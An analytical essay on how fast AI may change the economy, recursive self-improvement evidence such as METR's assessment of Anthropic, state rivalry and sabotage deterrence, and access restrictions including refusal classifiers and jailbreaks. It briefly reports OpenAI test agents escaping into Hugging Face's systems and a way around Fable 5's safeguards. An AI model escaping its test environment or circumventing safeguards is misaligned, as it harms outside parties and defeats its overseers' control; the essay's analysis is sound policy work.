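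These are opinions, and some of the people closest to the technology take much faster change seriously. In one of Anthropic's economic scenarios, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Narayanan himself, in the July 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework only "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement.

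### Slow benefits and fast harm

If AI changes the economy slowly, harms that depend on wide adoption will also arrive slowly. AI cannot put most accountants out of work before most firms use it for their accounts, and a faulty model cannot shut down a power station that has never installed it. Rules that keep AI out of hospitals for years also prevent it from causing accidents there during that time. Harms that don't depend on wide adoption could arrive sooner.

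A fraudster can adopt AI faster than a bank can because he has no regulator to satisfy and no staff to retrain. A model can also be good enough for crime years before it is good enough for legitimate business, because criminals can tolerate more mistakes. If one in twenty of a fraudster's messages contains an obvious mistake, he loses a few possible victims, whereas a bank that made mistakes at that rate would lose its customers.

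Jones adds that weak links, which delay the benefits, may speed up the risks. A firm can produce something only if every necessary step works, but an attacker can stop production by breaking one. If a payment system has ten essential parts, each with an independent 5% chance of failing under attack, the chance that at least one fails is 40%. If AI raises the chance for each part to 20%, the chance that at least one fails rises to 89%, while the bank that owns the system may see hardly any benefit from AI that year.

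Attackers face bottlenecks too when their projects are long. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. If planning takes a fifth of the time, making it instant would make the whole project only 1.25 times as fast. The argument that harm spreads faster than economic adoption is therefore much stronger for hacking and fraud than for biological weapons.

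Slow diffusion can make misuse worse, because organisations have to adopt defences too. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience rather than slow diffusion to limit misuse, but a water company that takes six years to adopt a new billing system may take as long to adopt a new security system. The slow adoption they forecast would therefore also delay their remedy, unless suppliers can strengthen everyone's defences at once, as browser makers do with automatic updates.

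Jones expects slow economic change but still wants far more spending on safety. He values a life at $10 million, a common figure in American policy, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of national income a year. He concedes that this calculation ignores how much the spending would reduce the risk, and considers a third of 1% of national income, about $100 billion a year, easy to justify.

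## Whether AI research done by AI is an exception

AI companies avoid most of the delays that slow a hospital or an insurer. They can put a new model to work on the day they finish training it, sometimes months before customers see it. No regulator has to approve it for internal use, the staff are already programmers, and a computer can check much of the output. If AI makes these companies better at building AI, capability could grow much faster than the history of electricity suggests.

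The mathematician Irving John Good described the extreme case in 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

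People now use "recursive self-improvement" in both a broad and a narrow sense. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, defines it as AI speeding up the development of future AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Recursive self-improvement has begun by OpenAI's definition, but no company has publicly shown the kind the newspaper describes. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said recursive self-improvement was part of the reason Google has recently released models faster, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). He gave no figures and added that Google would not give up human supervision entirely, so he must have meant something closer to OpenAI's definition.

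### An exception both sides accept

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI quickly becomes far more capable than people, and saw no need to plan for the world after one. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan allowed that recursive self-improvement could make the framework fail. This concession matters because Bostrom's takeover scenario and *AI 2027* both depend on recursive self-improvement.

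But Narayanan called one part of the talk "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement". He argued that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a good argument about jobs, because employers would still have to reorganise. It is less reassuring about hacking, which does not depend on firms adopting anything. OpenAI was still testing its agents internally when they attacked Hugging Face.

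In a note that September about Anthropic's chart of its automated research, Narayanan called the fully closed loop, in which AI builds better AI without people, an easier target for regulation than superintelligence. A regulator could ask a company who chose its experiments and who approved its last training run, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence. OpenAI, too, wants the law to require AI companies to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement.

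### When a loop feeds itself

Suppose each doubling of AI capability helps researchers enough to produce *r* further doublings that they would not otherwise have achieved. One doubling from outside, for instance from a new data centre, then leads to this many doublings in all:

1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If r is below 1, the terms shrink and the total is 1/(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the terms are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2. With r = 0.9, they add up to 10. If r is above 1, every term is larger than the last, and growth accelerates until something outside the formula stops it.

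A feedback loop that fades can still speed up progress substantially. If r stayed at 0.5, each doubling that people achieved by themselves would lead to a second one, so progress would be twice as fast as before but would not keep accelerating.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss a runaway case called hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with capability. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. That can't happen. Friction usually bends such curves into an S long before then, Genewein and colleagues note, but nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

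The formula leaves out computing power, and researchers may not have the chips they need to test an idea. It also leaves out the time experiments take. A training run may take six weeks however quickly someone thought of it. The third omission is the judgment needed to choose which of many possible experiments to run on the available chips. All three affect r, which also falls as easy ideas run out and rises when AI takes over another part of the work.

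In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a new paper that models whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. In September Cunningham and colleagues concluded that it was not yet. The writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. If his measure corresponds to r, then r was between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback was speeding up progress by only 11% to 25%.

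### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's index sorts the company's AI research and development by how much of the work Claude does by itself. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of it, up from under 1% in February, and none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work goes. Under the bottleneck formula, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its 26% instantly.

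OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. According to its November figures, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

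An outside test in July had less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had written the original papers rejected both of the resulting studies. Two studies are a small sample, and both companies have released stronger models since, but the result fits the view in *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) that AI has advanced far in carrying out research but is still limited in choosing its direction.

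Academic experiments also show improvement without much recursion. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited some of the numbers that store what it has learned and raised its score on maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session restarted from the original model, so the gains did not build on one another. Wen surveyed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but found no study that establishes reliably accelerating improvement.

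### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important measurement is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. From August to October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

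METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. In the simple model, this would mean that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which gives an r of about 0.4. That is well short of a runaway, but two to four times what Naam's estimate implied. The calculation assumes that the speed has settled, which may not be true, because METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time.

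The 1.9 figure warrants caution. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for AI to improve on. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that progress may also have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period.

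The evidence from public models alone is weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi concedes that these models could show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The system cards, the technical reports published with new models, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released and outsiders can't test.

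The public also cannot see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument, but it leaves the public having to take METR's word. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, when a story about ever faster progress would be worth a lot of money. However, METR reached its own conclusions and disclosed the redactions, so the timing is more a reason to want the evidence published than to reject the estimate.

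### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute, and the growth of training compute has not accelerated. If each used to supply half of the growth in capability, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra estimates that algorithms needed to improve two to three times as fast.

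Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment computing power)

With the same chips, discovering things three times as fast requires nine times the labour. Cotra's range of two to three therefore implies four to nine times the labour, and the true multiple may be about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close. However, METR called those polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

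OpenAI's survey of its own researchers suggests a smaller multiplier. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Under Cotra's formula, a team whose agents multiplied its labour by ten should be willing to give up 90% of its computing power. Giving up 30% corresponds to a multiplier of 1.4, and giving up 40% of the staff to 1.7. The answers are hypothetical and come from a different company, and people may misjudge the value of something they use every day, but the gap between 1.4 and 12 is too large to ignore.

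Even if Cotra is right about the tenfold increase, it can be read in two ways. She thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Someone who expects bottlenecks could point out that ten times the labour produced only twice the progress. On the same assumptions, quadrupling the original pace would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the labour, even before good ideas become scarcer. AI labour might grow that much, since OpenAI's researchers each ran 11 times as much agent work in October as in May. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

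### Who chooses what to try

Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every separate research task, because someone still has to decide what to delegate and whether the results are good. A researcher with enough agents could start a thousand experiments overnight, but if she needs ten minutes to understand each result, she would take about four working weeks to read them all. He advises people to develop agency, taste and judgement, which he expects to become more valuable as AI does more of the other work.

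She could have another AI read the results. The bottleneck therefore depends partly on ability and partly on her decision to read them herself. Competition pushes researchers to hand that work to AI, as Branwen predicted when he argued that tools would turn into agents.

Accounts from OpenAI's researchers give some evidence about AI's ability to do research. They credited people with every central idea in the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some complained that agents lack "research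 taste", but one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

Anthropic has a benchmark for taste in AI safety research. Zvi reports that once testers remove a shortcut, newer models score lower than older ones, in some cases below chance. He suggests that the questions may partly measure agreement with Anthropic's research philosophy. If he's right, the benchmark is poor evidence for a lasting human advantage and no evidence that the advantage is disappearing.

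People who expect the bottleneck to vanish think models will learn judgement as they learn other skills. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, put the chance of a system training a stronger successor with no human involved at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He based this mainly on trends in benchmarks, which measure how well models carry out tasks much better than they measure how well models choose them. In November the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned on a podcast that superintelligent AI researchers could arrive within a year if trends continue.

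Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. Common Dreams reported the warning along with Hinton's remark that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that there was no risk of superintelligence. Unlike her, Wang sees unreleased models, but neither offered a measurement in that exchange, so it adds little to what METR found.

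According to The Random Archivist's personal blog, *2027*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra rates the model High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined High as help comparable to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to such an engineer equipped with a 2024 model. The High rating is therefore a claim that the model is an excellent assistant, which falls far short of a claim that it can improve AI without human researchers.

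Even fully automated AI research might not produce superintelligence in every field. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automation is not enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An automated laboratory needs scores to judge whether its next model is better, and good scores are easy to find for programming and mathematics but hard to find for running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. The laboratory could therefore produce models that are extraordinary at hacking long before it produced one that could manage a hospital competently.

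## What AI changes between states

If AI speeds up AI research in one country and not in another, a small lead could grow into a large one. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority so large that rivals cannot undo it. People who expect such an advantage think a state gains power by having a technology first, so its government should guard its best models and slow its rivals. Other scholars think a state gains power by using a technology widely, wherever it was invented. On their view, a government should train engineers and help ordinary firms adopt AI.

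### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known argument that the first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They think a state that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm the others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, for instance with a weapon that gave it military dominance. Their central proposal is a form of deterrence, but they also want to keep advanced AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states and to make sure that the United States does not fall behind.

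During the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could launch a nuclear attack without expecting destruction in return, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a similar standoff over AI, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". In their account, no state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence because each knows its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals would have a reason to do so whether or not the builders could control the AI, since it would endanger everyone else in either case, and the builders too if they lost control.

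A state might escalate its sabotage in steps, beginning with spying, then secretly corrupting a rival's training run, then openly attacking a data centre's computers or power supply, and bombing it only as a last resort. Each side would have to know in advance what the other was prepared to do, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. The authors also propose inspections and joint off-switches. They point out that nuclear deterrence needed maintenance too. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, which kept both vulnerable to each other's missiles.

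### Would the threat work?

Rivals can deter a project only if they can see how far it has got. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only place the speed-up in the company's progress between 1.5 and 2.8 times. Foreign spies would have less information. Better intelligence might not settle the question either. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also points out that the developers' security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals from stealing a model but weak enough to let foreign governments watch and sabotage the project.

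Stopping a project is also hard. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to bombing but a weaker one to covert sabotage, since a project that depends on one large training run may be fairly easy to disrupt. Any deterrence this creates would probably be temporary, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, because hardware and algorithms will improve. If the number of chips needed for a given capability halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years, and a government could hide those much more easily.

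Nobody has agreed where the red line for sabotage is. One candidate in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it had built a model, Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release, and there is no public sign that any state tried to sabotage it. Supporters of deterrence can reply that Mythos Preview was far from superintelligence and that successful covert sabotage would stay secret. Still, when this plausible red line was crossed, governments and central banks asked for access to the model.

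Mazarr expects the same at every later stage, because he thinks superintelligence will arrive in a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields. If AI research accelerates sharply, the steps may come too fast for a rival to respond, but the rival would still not know which ones to respond to.

He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War gets the logic backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could win by striking first, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Each would be threatening to start a conflict over a guess about what its rival's computers might soon be able to do.

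The danger grows if some officials have never heard of the arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* points out that it works only if the important people on every side already believe in it. A general who doesn't believe in it might mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of a war.

Competition over AI might lead states to sabotage each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, although both would gain from cooperating. In the one-round version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Real governments deal with each other for decades and can punish or reward earlier behaviour, so the result is better read as a warning about incentives than as a prediction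 of what the two countries will do.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its capabilities. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a sudden advance in AI. Participants who thought the advance gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the US government's usual procedures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats a race driven by this belief as a serious danger in itself. So far, according to Mazarr, neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be acting as though it were about to lose everything.

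### Nuclear weapons after AI

A lead in AI would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it removed that power's ability to retaliate. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could. North Korea has a tiny economy, 7% of the population of the United States and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon argues that if such a large advantage in wealth and arms achieves so little, it is hard to see why faster growth or better drones would achieve much more.

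A successful first strike has to destroy almost all of the enemy's nuclear forces at once. Suppose a country has 110 submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, and an attacker with excellent AI has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys them all only 33% of the time. At 99.9% each, it succeeds 90% of the time, which leaves a 10% risk of losing cities to retaliation. The attacker could not test the plan beforehand, so it would not know which of these figures was right.

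The calculation is less reassuring for states with small arsenals. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher would destroy all ten in a ten-launcher arsenal about 90% of the time, so North Korea, Fearon's own example, has more to fear than Russia. The calculation also assumes that launchers fail independently, but a cyberattack on the command system could disable them all at once. Fearon replies that states can disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and that the damage would be temporary unless the attacker followed the cyberattack with bombs or overthrew the government.

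The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes the opposite view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). It argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. The country leading in AI could then quickly build what it needs for a first strike, while a country with weaker AI could not build countermeasures in time.

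This argument depends on using better models to build factories and weapons, and the equivalent step was slow for earlier technologies. The weaker country also has cheap options that don't require advanced AI. Fearon mentions decoys, submarines in large lakes and bombs smuggled into the attacker's territory. For now, he has the better case about large, well-hidden arsenals. He accepts that AI could weaken deterrence for a while and that the arms race to restore it would also be dangerous.

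Fearon expects AI to matter more in limited wars. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that the technology will favour the defender once both sides have it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that governments worry too much about who invents a technology. In the 1980s, American policymakers feared that Japan would overtake the United States because it dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, 2024), but it never did. Ding attributes this to computers spreading faster and further through the American economy, which led to the productivity boom of the 1990s.

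Ding finds the same pattern in two earlier industrial revolutions (discussed in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Britain pulled ahead in the first because it had many mechanical engineers who could install machines in ordinary factories and were in touch with both scientists and entrepreneurs. Some of its workers learned mechanics at evening lectures. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. Ding also compares a larger group of countries and finds evidence linking training in software engineering to the spread of computers.

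A simple sum shows why the better inventor can lose:

benefit = capability × share of the economy that uses it

A country with less capable AI can benefit more if it uses AI more widely. In an invented example, a country whose AI has a capability of 1.0 and is used in 20% of the economy gets a benefit of 0.20, while a country with a capability of 0.8 and 40% use gets 0.32, which is 60% more. The first country would need a capability of 1.6 to catch up without wider use. This calculation counts only benefits. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, would subtract accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that adopted AI carelessly could lose part of its advantage.

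The sum also leaves out the size of the economy. The reviewer David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States mainly because it had half as many people. China has four times the American population, so it can match America's total output with only a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that a large population also requires spending on welfare and internal security, and that Japan was a serious challenger. Japan's total output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now around 65%.

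Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, complains that the theory can be used to identify the winning technology only in hindsight, and that it gives politicians little to act on because the benefits take decades to appear. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs in patents, and that governments can at least learn from his theory what to avoid. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI and would harm itself by turning away Chinese students. His history supports the claim about long-term economic leadership fairly well, but it covers only three industrial revolutions. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also reviewed the book, ask whether AI might be a special case because it could drive its own spread by replacing workers.

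### Advantages that need no diffusion

About 10,000 people, roughly 0.02% of Britain's population, worked at Bletchley Park, where the country read German military messages during the Second World War. By Ding's standard the technology had hardly spread, but it still helped Britain protect its shipping in the Atlantic. That standard fails in such cases because one small unit can use the capability on behalf of a whole country. It also fails when a task has a threshold, since a model that nearly breaks a code is useless to a spy.

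A secret lead in code-breaking may be decisive in one crisis without lasting for years. Germany would have changed its methods if it had known that Britain was reading its messages, and the NSA's warning about encryption gives every government a reason to replace old codes.

Much military power does depend on how widely AI spreads through the armed forces, if not through the economy. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, RAND, 2026) advises the American military to use AI to field forces in greater numbers, deceive the enemy, decentralise command and withstand cyberattacks. An army gains little from these uses until it has bought equipment in quantity and trained its officers to fight differently. Fearon similarly expects the largest military gains to go to whichever country uses AI to reorganise its arms industry.

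Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate, deeper analysis. That leaves a large gap in the normal technology view. They expect cautious customers, regulators and liability to slow the use of unreliable systems, but a hacking unit has no customers, and generals who fear defeat may accept failures that a hospital would not. Someone could therefore accept their whole economic argument and still believe that AI will give one state a dangerous military advantage, and their essay cannot settle whether that danger justifies export controls.

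A government could also gain power over its own citizens without AI spreading widely. Police states have needed many people to listen to calls and read letters, and AI could do most of that work. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI surveillance could strengthen totalitarian rule. Rulers also depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn, in a report Fearon cites, that a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person.

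### How governments behave

The United States has treated the most advanced AI chips as a strategic technology by restricting their export to China since 2022, but it has not been consistent. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Nvidia still assumed no revenue from Chinese data centres in its August 2026 forecast, according to HotHardware.

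Ding thinks American policymakers focus too much on stopping inventions from leaking to China. But his own theory supports chip controls more than he acknowledges, because countries need chips to run AI as well as to train it. If controls cut the second country's capability from 0.8 to 0.6 and left its adoption at 40%, its benefit would be 0.24, still more than the first country's 0.20. If a shortage of chips also held adoption to 25%, the benefit would fall to 0.15. Whether controls would have this effect depends on how many chips China can make or smuggle, and on how quickly freely available models catch up.

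Access to the best models has become another source of inequality between states. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it gave access to a consortium and more than 40 other organisations. The consortium's named members, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, are all American. Officials from Canada, Germany, South Korea, India and elsewhere expressed concern or asked to use the model to find weaknesses in their financial systems, according to QOSHE's *The Making of a Mythos* (2026), a commentary from an Indian defence institute. The searches that found the old flaw in OpenBSD cost about $20,000 in total. Almost any government could pay that, so the obstacle is getting a private company's permission to use the model. Britain's AISI tested the model, but a state without such an arrangement has to wait for others to find flaws in the software it uses.

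*Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, a Financial Times column published in The Irish Times in June 2026, called for a disarmament treaty between the United States and China, though its writer expected regulation to fail. The two governments agreed to something much more modest in September. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

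Neither part limits what anyone may build. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why a treaty with such limits would be hard to enforce. Military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies first agree on ways to make military systems recognisable, such as special hardware.

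An incident channel between governments could prevent a war without requiring inspectors. If AI agents being tested at an American laboratory escaped into a Chinese bank's systems, as OpenAI's agents did into Hugging Face's, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation through the channel would help, but only if the Chinese government believed it.

This conduct fits a technology that is both commercial and strategic. The American government would be unlikely to offer its main rival powerful chips for a share of the revenue if it thought a decisive advantage was close. It also would not need export licences or an incident channel if AI were only an ordinary product. Encryption is a precedent, since the United States classified it as a munition for export until 1996 while banks used it every day. However, government behaviour is weak evidence about AI itself, because officials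 also respond to chip makers who want sales and to voters who fear China.

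## Restricting access and strengthening defences

Restricting a model protects people only until someone offers an equally capable model without the restriction. Defences can take days to put in place, for a browser update, or years, for industrial equipment. Whether containment or resilience works better therefore depends largely on how long restrictions last and how long defences take to put in place. Researchers obtained the first good evidence about both in 2026.

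### Five places to restrict access

Governments and developers can intervene while someone is building a model, while its parameters are on a server, or when people start to use it.

| Restriction | Whom it stops | Whom it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | States and companies that want to train their own frontier model | People who run a model that already exists |
| Limits on training | Developers who obey the law or keep their promises | Rivals in other countries |
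| Protection against theft | Most criminals | The best intelligence services, and anyone who trains a similar model |
| Release to vetted users | Strangers, including many defenders | Owners of a comparable open-weight model |
| Refusals in public versions | People who give up after a few attempts | Skilled users who find a way around them |

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, but running a finished one takes far fewer. If training took 100,000 chips and running one copy took eight, someone who downloaded the parameters could run the model with less than a ten-thousandth of the developer's chips. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival state, but they hardly affect a criminal gang once anyone has published the parameters of a comparable model. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman proposes using such choke points to gain time. He also wants audits, international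 treaties and licences for the most capable systems.

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes every restriction the developer places on its customers, so vetting customers achieves much less if a foreign intelligence service already has a copy. A state that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, though, whereas an open-weight release gives it to everybody. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of security against such theft, from one that stops amateurs to one that could stop the most capable states.

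### Access for vetted users

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good model. But the company warned that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences could be severe (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

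OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. A skilled researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak to find the critical PHP vulnerabilities known as php2shell and worked with PHP's maintainers to fix them, according to Hacktron's *php2shell*. In September OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. The company said it would give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

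Vetting keeps out criminals who cannot pass for a respectable organisation, but it also keeps out most defenders. A small hospital, for example, benefits only when its software suppliers use the model to fix their products. Vetted release therefore works best for software that a few large suppliers maintain, such as browsers and operating systems.

### Refusals in public versions

A developer that sells a model to everybody can still block dangerous requests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable's most important safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and stop the model when a request or an answer looks harmful. As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made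 this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Because attackers are rare, a classifier that catches nearly all of their questions can still block far more harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of every million security questions come from attackers, and that a classifier blocks 99% of those and 5% of the rest. It would stop 99 attackers' questions and about 50,000 harmless ones, a ratio of roughly 500 harmless questions to each dangerous one. Many of the people it turned away would be defenders, since they ask about the same flaws.

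Users can sometimes get past the safeguards with unusual wording, known as a jailbreak. Anthropic says most jailbreaks unlock either something inside the safety margin or a single harmful behaviour. It worries most about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

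Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others are drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would measure how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools (its uplift), how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak adds almost no uplift if a weaker model that anyone can use gives the same answer. The US government had to make this kind of judgement without an agreed scale three days after Fable 5 came out.

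### The suspension of Fable 5

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

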